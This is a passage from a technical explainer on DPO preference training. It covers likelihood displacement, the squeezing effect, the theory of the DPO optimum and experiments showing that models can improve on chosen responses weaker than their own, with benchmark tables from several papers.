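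This happened because, for over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", what the two responses have in common largely cancels out, and the remaining difference has little to do with refusing. Consistent with this, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each.

However, training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate. Cancellation explains this less well, because both responses in each pair are compliant. Perhaps favouring one harmful answer over another also teaches the model that harmful answers are acceptable.

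Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Training on a separate set of responses, written by various models and labelled by people, also prevented the fall and made the chosen responses more likely. Fresh responses therefore don't guarantee safety, since the dataset that reduced refusals consisted of the models' own outputs.

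One drawback of filtering is that it discards most of the data. In this experiment, keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more than 15% were kept. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that pairs of similar responses can still contain useful information about which response is better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also challenges filtering out difficult pairs and proposes a different way to train on them.

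The experiment shows that correct labels are not enough to make a model refuse unsafe requests. Every pair with one refusal and one non-refusal favoured the refusal, but the model still learned to comply. The results don't show that DPO usually makes models less safe, since the models were small by current standards and the dataset consisted entirely of unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

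### The squeezing effect

Besides similarity between the two responses, another possible cause is what Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, they tracked many kinds of response during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. Almost all of them became less likely, which they attributed to this effect.

The effect comes from the softmax. When training pushes a token down, the update lowers that token's logit and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. The table shows one such update of size 1 for three tokens. In both rows, the leading token starts just over five times as likely as the middle one.

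| Case | Leading token | Middle token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token is unlikely | 0.800 to 0.902 | 0.150 to 0.088 | 0.050 to 0.010 |
| Rejected token is likely | 0.421 to 0.623 | 0.079 to 0.083 | 0.500 to 0.294 |

In the top row, the middle token loses 41% of its probability, although training never targeted it. The leading token gains all the probability that the other two lose. In the bottom row, the rejected token starts with much more probability to lose, and the middle token gains slightly. Squeezing is therefore worst when training lowers the probability of something the model was already unlikely to write.

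DPO pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Where the two responses share the same preceding text, these pushes have opposite effects on the logits of all tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones, so those effects cancel. After the responses diverge, the model predicts the rejected tokens in a different context from the chosen ones, and nothing directly offsets the downward push. The effects then spread to similar contexts because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

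Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each position in the chosen response, they found the model's most likely token. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63, while that of almost everything else fell. This supports the squeezing account, but preference training usually makes fewer passes, so the effect is probably weaker in a typical run.

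Training on old preference data is especially prone to this problem. A strong model is unlikely to write the weak rejected responses in an old dataset, so making them even less likely moves probability towards whatever was already most likely. If the model's usual answers are better than both responses in the pair, this may do little harm at first. With longer training, its responses can become less varied, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is why some models start repeating phrases after DPO. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), argues that on-policy rejected responses reduce squeezing because they start out more likely.

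Ren and Sutherland also found that fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO weakened the effect. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT picked the resulting model's responses over the standard model's 69% of the time, and Claude picked them 60% of the time. This is a poor remedy for a model that already writes better responses than both the chosen and rejected ones, because the fine-tuning would first train it to imitate them.

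Reinforcement learning has similar problems, even though the policy learns from its own outputs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gain little probability under GRPO or even lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies two causes in agents that use tools. One is wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability, as in the squeezing effect, and the other is wrong answers whose representations resemble those of correct ones, as in the CHES analysis. Both mechanisms can therefore operate in the same run.

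### Other explanations

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, attribute displacement to an imbalance between the two halves of the DPO loss. They calculate how strongly the loss responds to a change in each response's probability and find that

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \pi(y_r)}{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \pi(y_c)} = -\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)}$$

If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the DPO loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the chosen one's. On this account, DPO increasingly suppresses the rejected response and loses its ability to make the chosen one more likely. The chosen response then tends to become less likely too, because the two often share many tokens and patterns.

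In an experiment with a small neural network that picks among ten responses to each of four prompts, the preferred responses first gained probability and later lost it, while responses outside the dataset became more likely. The decline was mildest when both the preferred and rejected responses started out likely.

The formula is correct but explains less than it seems to, because models don't adjust probabilities directly. The imbalance disappears when the gradient is taken with respect to log-probabilities, where the gradients for the two responses are equal in size and opposite in sign. Both gradients also shrink as the gap between the responses grows. The experiment shows that displacement can occur in a very simple network, but similarity and squeezing better explain why the chosen response becomes less likely.

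A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states that a small DPO step makes a response more likely if its true winning probability is higher than its model-implied winning probability, and less likely if it is lower. The true winning probability is how often a judge would prefer the response to those it is paired with. The model-implied winning probability is how often the response should win according to the policy's current implicit rewards.

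At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every implied winning probability is 50%. A response that scores 8 and is paired only with 6s wins every time, so the theorem predicts that it will become more likely. If more than half of its pairs are with 9s, it should become less likely. The probability of a response that appears in no pair doesn't change. By this reasoning, an 8 can become more likely even when the model's own responses usually score 9, because the dataset doesn't pair it with them.

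By itself, the theorem implies that displacement should never happen with a single pair, because the chosen response wins 100% of the time in the data and its implied probability of winning is always lower. Consistent with this, Kim, Bai and colleagues found that one step on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. With many pairs, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute to responses with related meanings influencing each other.

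Razin and colleagues observed displacement even with a single pair. This is compatible with the theorem, which considers only each response's effect on itself and not its effect on others. In a real model, pushing down "Never" also affects "No". The theorem is therefore most useful for describing the direct push on each response, which these indirect effects can outweigh.

Part of the fall may simply be arithmetic. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average implicit reward under the trained policy, for responses sampled from the reference model, is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy has changed at all. Suppose a model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, so their average falls by 0.22 even though the total probability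 is the same.

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model learns to write like those responses, the same arithmetic applies to them, and their average log-probability has to fall. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues skipped this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero. But Razin and colleagues also observed displacement without the fine-tuning, so it can't be the only cause.

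### When the model should write the preferred response less often

A developer may want the chosen response to become less likely if it is worse than what the model usually writes. Suppose a model can give only four responses to a prompt, with scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3. The dataset labels the 8 as chosen and the 6 as rejected. In all three outcomes below, the 8 is five times as likely as the 6, so the DPO loss is the same.

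| | Scores 9 | Scores 8 (chosen) | Scores 6 (rejected) | Scores 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.25 |
| Chosen falls, best response gains | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 8.66 |
| Chosen falls, worst response gains | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 7.16 |
| Chosen rises | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8.24 |

The chosen response's probability falls by the same amount in the best outcome and the worst. When it rises, the model is no better than before, because much of the added probability comes from the 9. A loss that forces the chosen response's probability up would rule out both the best and the worst outcomes here.

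Likewise, a clumsy refusal from an old dataset can safely lose probability to a better-written refusal, but not to a fluent harmful answer.

A large fall in probability may also involve only a small part of the response. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined how training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO changed each token's probability. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. One such token is enough to make a whole response far less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities don't change. Im and colleagues argue that this is why DPO can improve a model's writing despite displacement. The fall may even be an improvement if the token is a poor word that a stronger model would avoid.

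Experiments also show that raising the probability of the chosen responses does not always make a model better. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using several losses and settings. They compared the log-probability of the chosen responses with how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of other models. The best results usually came at intermediate log-probabilities. A slight fall in log-probability was associated with more varied and better answers, but a larger fall made the answers worse. However, models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability were better at recalling facts, so the best level depends on the task.

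Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that the preferred response's likelihood has fallen too far. One is a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Under DPO, entropy first rose as the preferred response's tokens lost some of their lead, then fell as the model began to favour other tokens too strongly. Answer quality often began to decline when entropy did. The other is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes the output more random and can lead a model to mix languages.

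Preference training also often fails to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Several widely used models scored below 60% on common datasets even after preference training. When they trained Pythia with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when held-out loss was lowest.

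This number is so low because DPO rewards an improvement over the reference model's ranking, whether or not the chosen response ends up ahead. If the rejected response's log-probability starts 10 higher than the chosen response's and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313 before the ranking flips. If it starts 50 higher, the loss has to fall to 0.007. A model can therefore reduce its loss a great deal while still assigning the rejected response a higher probability.

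Ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that both rose early in DPO training, while the model was still close to the reference model. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Ranking accuracy measures how the policy ranks fixed responses from the dataset, whereas win rate measures the quality of the responses it writes. If the policy already writes better than the dataset, it may rarely produce anything like either response in a pair, so ranking them correctly is weak evidence about the quality of its own answers.

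To find out which responses have become more likely, a developer has to sample answers to the same prompts before and after training and have a judge compare the two sets, with unsafe requests as a separate group. Tracking the average log-probability of the model's earlier answers can't replace this comparison, because that average falls whenever the policy changes, whether the answers improve or get worse. The identity from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues shows this.

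## Can a model improve on preferred responses weaker than its own?

It can, at least when the preferred responses are only moderately weaker. Imitating weak responses usually makes a model worse, but in several experiments a model improved by learning to prefer weak responses to even weaker ones. Researchers disagree about how much the quality of the preferred responses limits the gain.

Geng and colleagues ran most of these experiments. Let $M$ be the model to be improved and $\mu(x,y)$ the utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$, which can be any measure of quality. Their delta learning hypothesis holds that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

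1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already write, so SFT on it makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves $M$ beyond the utility of the chosen response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so it can be true even if the model learns nothing from many pairs. The second condition is also easy to meet when the model starts well above the chosen response. If the chosen response scores 8, a model that drops from 9 to 8.5 still meets it. The experiments therefore use a stricter test and check whether the model improves on its starting point.

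### Imitation and comparison on the same weak data

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model whose Chatbot Arena rating was close to or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs, and tested them on eight benchmarks. The table gives the averages and some individual scores.

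| Model | Benchmark | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average of eight | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of eight | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| | IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| | MATH (competition problems) | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| | HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |

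SFT most hurt instruction following and open-ended answers. The 8B model lost 18 points on IFEval and almost two thirds of its AlpacaEval 2 score, but less than a point on programming.

The DPO gains are much smaller than the SFT losses. For the 8B model, DPO ended 8.4 points above SFT but only 0.6 above the starting point. The experiment is strong evidence that DPO avoids the damage from imitation, but weaker evidence that it adds something new. Like the 80% figure for UltraFeedback, the filter was based on comparing models rather than individual responses, so some of the chosen responses may have been better than what Llama would have written.

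### Two controlled tests

Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headers in a response so that they could control the quality delta exactly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headers per response. The researchers trained copies of it on responses with fixed numbers of headers, then counted how many headers the copies wrote.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headers afterwards |
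|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headers | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headers | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headers | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headers | 2 headers | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headers | 3 headers | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headers | 3 headers | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headers reduced the number of headers it wrote, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer three headers to two raised the number to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data. Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated headers, and pairs with equal numbers of headers changed almost nothing, so the effect came from which response in each pair had more headers, not from DPO in general.

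This is a great success by the experiment's definition of utility, but the model had begun to turn nearly every word into a header. The result shows that a model can extrapolate from a difference between two weak responses, and that it may extrapolate further than a reader would want.

In the other controlled test, the paired responses were meant to differ in overall quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts, always picking the most likely next token. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, so no chosen response was better than what the 8B model could already write. Some of the labels must be wrong, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer.

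The average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Scores improved on seven of the eight benchmarks and fell by 1.3 points on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Preferring the smaller model's answers lowered the average to 63.2. SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, so further imitation can hurt performance even when the examples are no worse than the model's usual output.

The 0.4-point gain is small, and about half of it came from IFEval, where repeated runs of the same model can differ by about a point. Training with the labels reversed, on the same text and with the same loss, lowered the average, which makes the result more convincing. But the two versions ended only 1.1 points apart, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

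### Post-training with two small models

The largest test used Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers built their preference data from 271,000 prompts. Strong models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote the responses, and GPT-4o scored them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. The developers then trained an intermediate model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on the resulting pairs with DPO to produce Tülu-3-8B-DPO.

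Geng and colleagues kept the intermediate model and the prompts but changed how the responses were produced. One small model wrote all the chosen responses and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them. When the model writing the chosen responses had 3 billion parameters, generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks, on which Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 57.2 before preference training.

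| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Tülu after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 6.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 | 5.8 |

The best weak dataset matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average and the original ones at 4.44.

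However, Qwen 2.5 3B was not weaker than Tülu at everything. Their averages were almost the same, but their scores on individual benchmarks were very different:

| Benchmark | Tülu before | Qwen 3B | Tülu after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| BigBenchHard (general reasoning) | 69.2 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
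| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |

On the first four of these 11 benchmarks, where Qwen was weaker than Tülu, Tülu gained an average of 2.6 points, mostly from IFEval. On the other seven, where Qwen was stronger, Tülu gained an average of 8.1 points. So a good part of the overall 6.2-point gain may come from imitating a stronger model. But Tülu also finished well above Qwen on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2, which imitation alone would not explain.

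The dataset from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B is a better test of the hypothesis, because Qwen 1.5B, which wrote the preferred responses, scored 11.4 points below Tülu on average. Tülu still gained 2.1 points on average. Qwen 1.5B was stronger than Tülu on MATH, where Tülu gained 8.7 points, but the average gain on the other ten benchmarks was about 1.35 points. Programming scores fell by around 2 points. With the Llama pairs, Tülu's GSM8K score rose by 5.5 points, even though Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below Tülu on that benchmark.

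Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B and found no single difference common to all of them. On some mathematics and programming prompts, only the larger model was right. On some factual questions, it gave more detail. When a short answer would do, it sometimes showed its reasoning while the smaller model gave only the answer.

Three further checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on one particular setup. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9 instead of 63.4. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, gave 62.4. Training OLMo-2-7B-SFT on responses from the same two Qwen models raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data. These scores don't include safety, and all the preference-trained Tülu models became easier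 to jailbreak.

### How large a delta, and how weak a response?

Geng and colleagues next made 21 datasets, one for every pair of Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and a dataset's quality delta is the difference between its two models' average scores.

Tülu improved more as the delta grew, up to about 0.55, but larger deltas brought no further gain. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend despite its different origin. Both that dataset and the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs had deltas above 0.55, which may explain why they performed about equally well.

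The 1.5B-over-0.5B dataset did worse than its delta predicted. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen 1.5B was the only chosen model substantially weaker than Tülu. On this view, a large delta can make up for a somewhat weak chosen response, but only partly for a very weak one.

Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, although the labels were presumably right on average. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful here because both responses are much better than the policy's own, so the model unlearns good behavior. If that is right, displacement should do less harm to a strong model trained on old responses. But training on the 32B-over-14B pairs didn't make Tülu worse in this way, so having two strong responses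 close in quality can't be the whole explanation.

They also compared datasets by the strength of the model that wrote the chosen responses. SFT improved Tülu only when that model was stronger than Tülu, and stronger models gave larger gains. DPO helped at every level, but its gains levelled off once the model was about as good as Tülu. DPO with chosen responses from Qwen 3B even beat SFT on responses from the 72B model, although SFT may have added little because Tülu had already learned from responses by GPT-4o and people.

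This comparison used only the best dataset for each chosen model. Qwen 72B had six possible partners and Qwen 1.5B only one, so the stronger models had more chances to produce a good result. That makes the levelling-off more notable, but Qwen 1.5B may have done worse partly because it had only one attempt.

### Olmo 3 and saturated imitation

The Allen Institute for AI, where several members of Geng's team worked, then used delta learning in its Olmo 3 models of late 2025. For the Think versions, which reason at length before answering, it used 200,000 prompts for preference training. It took the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, both in thinking mode. It filtered only the chosen responses, since a mistake in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful.

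On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT on the chosen responses lowered scores on all ten benchmarks, while DPO raised scores on seven.

| | Average of ten | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
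| Olmo after SFT on chosen | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Olmo after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

This shows that preference training can still teach a model something from responses that no longer help as examples. It doesn't show that a model can surpass its chosen responses, because those came from Qwen 3 32B, which was much stronger than Olmo both before and after training. For the same reason, the result meets only the part of the hypothesis's first condition that requires SFT to do harm.

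The Olmo developers suspect that imitating a stronger model hurt because its responses were weaker than the reasoning traces Olmo had already learned from, which came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. The extra round of SFT may itself also have done some damage, as it did when Llama imitated its own answers. In either case, a developer can't tell from a benchmark comparison between two models whether SFT on the stronger one's outputs will help.

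The advantage from DPO persisted through later reinforcement learning. The Olmo developers trained the 7B model for 1,000 steps on tasks with automatic or model-based scoring, starting either from the SFT model or from the version after DPO. Average scores on the same ten benchmarks were:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

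In this single run, reinforcement learning only reduced DPO's lead from 2.6 to 2.2 points. The two starting points led to similar scores on tasks that reinforcement learning trained directly, but DPO kept its lead on some tasks it did not train. The DPO model was also more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This suggests that preference training did more than make the model more consistent at giving answers it could already find.

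For the Instruct versions, which answer without long reasoning, the developers also wanted pairs ranked by a judge. They first updated an older recipe, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the responses. The new dataset performed no better than the old one, and sometimes worse. Most of the new models were so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed.

They fixed this by making the rejected responses worse. They included responses from weaker models for every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one. The new judged pairs outperformed the old dataset, and combining them with pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B worked better than either kind alone.

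Performance on different tasks peaked after different amounts of training and then declined, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset. They also limited the difference in length between the two responses in conversational pairs to 100 tokens, because the chosen responses tended to be longer, which taught the model to be verbose.

### Do the preferred answers have to be correct?

Geng and colleagues note that earlier research had already found gains from pairs of wrong answers when the chosen one was closer to being right. Delta learning may therefore help even in mathematics, which seems like a hard case because a well-argued wrong answer is still wrong.

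In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model already strong at mathematics. They compared two sets of preference pairs on mathematical problems. In the strong set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses, and an automatic check labeled correct ones as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. The weak set paired chosen responses from s1, a 7-billion-parameter model, with rejected responses from its 3-billion-parameter version, without checking the answers.

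SFT on the chosen responses from s1-7B made Nemotron worse, while SFT on those from DeepSeek-R1 made it better. DPO improved Nemotron by about the same amount with either set, so the source of the chosen responses mattered very little for preference training, at least in mathematics.

They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores on other sciences and programming rose steadily. A judge model rated how well each reasoning step followed from the one before, from 1 to 5. The gap in this rating between chosen and rejected responses was 0.96 when the chosen responses came from s1-7B and 2.08 when they came from Nemotron-49B.

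Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement outside mathematics to the wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. But with the rejected model fixed, a stronger chosen model both widens that gap and raises the absolute quality of the chosen responses, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

To find out how much correctness matters, they used answers by Nemotron-4B to 3,500 problems and made all four combinations of correct and incorrect. Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1% on mathematics, and every combination raised its score, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect worked best and incorrect over incorrect worst, which means that even choosing wrong answers over right ones gave a gain somewhere in between. On the other sciences, the differences were smaller still:

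| Chosen | Rejected | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. This is plausible because a response can reason well for twenty steps and then make an arithmetic error. But the experiment fits the delta learning hypothesis imperfectly. All the answers came from the same model, so when both answers in a pair are correct or both are incorrect, their source gives no reason to expect the chosen one to be better. When a wrong answer is chosen over a right one, the delta should be negative more often than positive.

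Some of the gain may therefore come from DPO itself, for example by making the model more decisive, rather than from the difference in quality between responses. Training on randomly labelled pairs from the same problems would help to settle this. In Geng's tests with Llama, reversed labels did harm and pairs with equal numbers of headers had almost no effect, so DPO does not always bring such a generic benefit.

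Lee and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the difference in quality within each pair matters. From the pairs in which s1-32B's response was preferred over s1-3B's, they selected those with the largest differences in one aspect of reasoning quality. Training on only the top 1,000 improved mathematics scores by up to about 2 percentage points. With the top 5,000, the model matched or exceeded the results from all 16,500. Selecting pairs by the difference in how coherently the steps followed each other worked most consistently.

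### The case for better chosen responses

Experiments also support the opposing view, that the chosen responses limit DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, the researchers collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied only the chosen response or only the rejected one. The delta in the table is the difference between the average reward scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

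| Chosen | Rejected | Delta | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 |

When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen responses raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. This alone doesn't separate the effect of the chosen responses' quality from that of the delta (the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses), because both increase together. But the low-over-worst and best-over-low datasets have similar deltas, and training on best-over-low, which has better chosen responses, gave a score 8.7 points higher. When the best response was always chosen, more than tripling the delta added only 2.9 points.

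A second set of experiments controlled the delta more carefully. With the delta held at about 3.5, improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0 and the scores on the three other reported benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.1 points. With the chosen responses held fixed, widening the delta from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added only 0.8.

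The results were less encouraging on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. Low-over-worst pairs raised AlpacaEval 2 only from 12.7 to 15.2 and lowered IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5. Even the best-over-worst pairs lowered IFEval by 2 points. A positive delta can thus improve open-ended answers while making the model worse at following precise instructions.

### Does the theory imply a ceiling?

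*What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports its emphasis on chosen responses with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come. If the two are drawn independently, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen ones than the rejected ones. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the best policy is $\pi_c$. In that case, training does pull the model to the level of the chosen responses. The paper uses this case to illustrate the ceiling it proposes.

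The formula doesn't imply such a ceiling in other cases. Suppose every response is either careful or careless. The chosen responses are careful 60% of the time, the rejected ones 40%, and the model's own 80%. Careful responses are then 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and careless ones are two thirds as common. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a careful response rise from 4 to 9, so the best policy is careful 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the paper's experiments, it is careful more than 99.9% of the time. Both policies are better than the chosen responses and the original model.

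This agrees with Geng's experiments and predicts the kind of excess seen with the headers. But it only shows what the loss rewards, which training may not achieve. In real data, the paired responses differ in many ways besides care, and the formula amplifies all of those differences.

The paper also has a theorem like that of Kim, Bai and colleagues, in which responses outside the data keep their probability. It too leaves out how responses affect each other, so it doesn't rule out delta learning. Geng and colleagues prove a theorem, for a simpler kind of model, on how two weak responses can make better ones more likely.

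The paper's analysis also indicates that reusing old data is likely to go wrong if a developer keeps the chosen responses fixed but replaces the rejected ones with fresh outputs from the policy. For small $\beta$, the paper shows that DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In its experiment on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain SFT scored 35.8, with similar results on the other benchmarks.

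Here the chosen responses were the best available, so imitating them helped. If the chosen responses are worse than the policy's own, the same method trains the model to imitate weaker text and avoid its own better answers. This effectively reverses the labels, as in Geng's experiment, where preferring the smaller model's answers did harm. An old chosen response therefore needs to be paired with an even weaker rejected response.

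### How far do the findings conflict?

Both sets of experiments show that weak chosen responses can help, but that their quality can matter a great deal. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, even the low-over-worst pairs from UltraFeedback doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score. Geng and colleagues also found that the weakest chosen responses helped, though they gave the smallest gain. Tülu scored 15.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B and 36.1 with those from Qwen 3B.

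The two papers also agree more about the delta than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues found that a larger delta stops helping beyond a certain point. If most of the datasets in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were already past that point, that would explain why widening the delta added little. The papers use different scoring models, so a delta of 0.55 on one scale can't be converted directly to the other.

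Findings conflict on whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are at least as good as the policy's own. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found steady gains as the chosen responses improved, up to the best ones. Those must have been better than Tülu's own as judged by AlpacaEval 2, since SFT on them nearly tripled Tülu's score.

Differences in measurement explain some of this. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, so a gain of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 alone would raise their average by only 0.8 points. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* bases its main comparison on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model picks the better of two answers and style matters more than it does on mathematics benchmarks. But measurement can't explain all of it, because training on Geng's weak pairs also gives a higher AlpacaEval 2 score than training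 on the original Tülu 3 data, 36.1 compared with 32.8.

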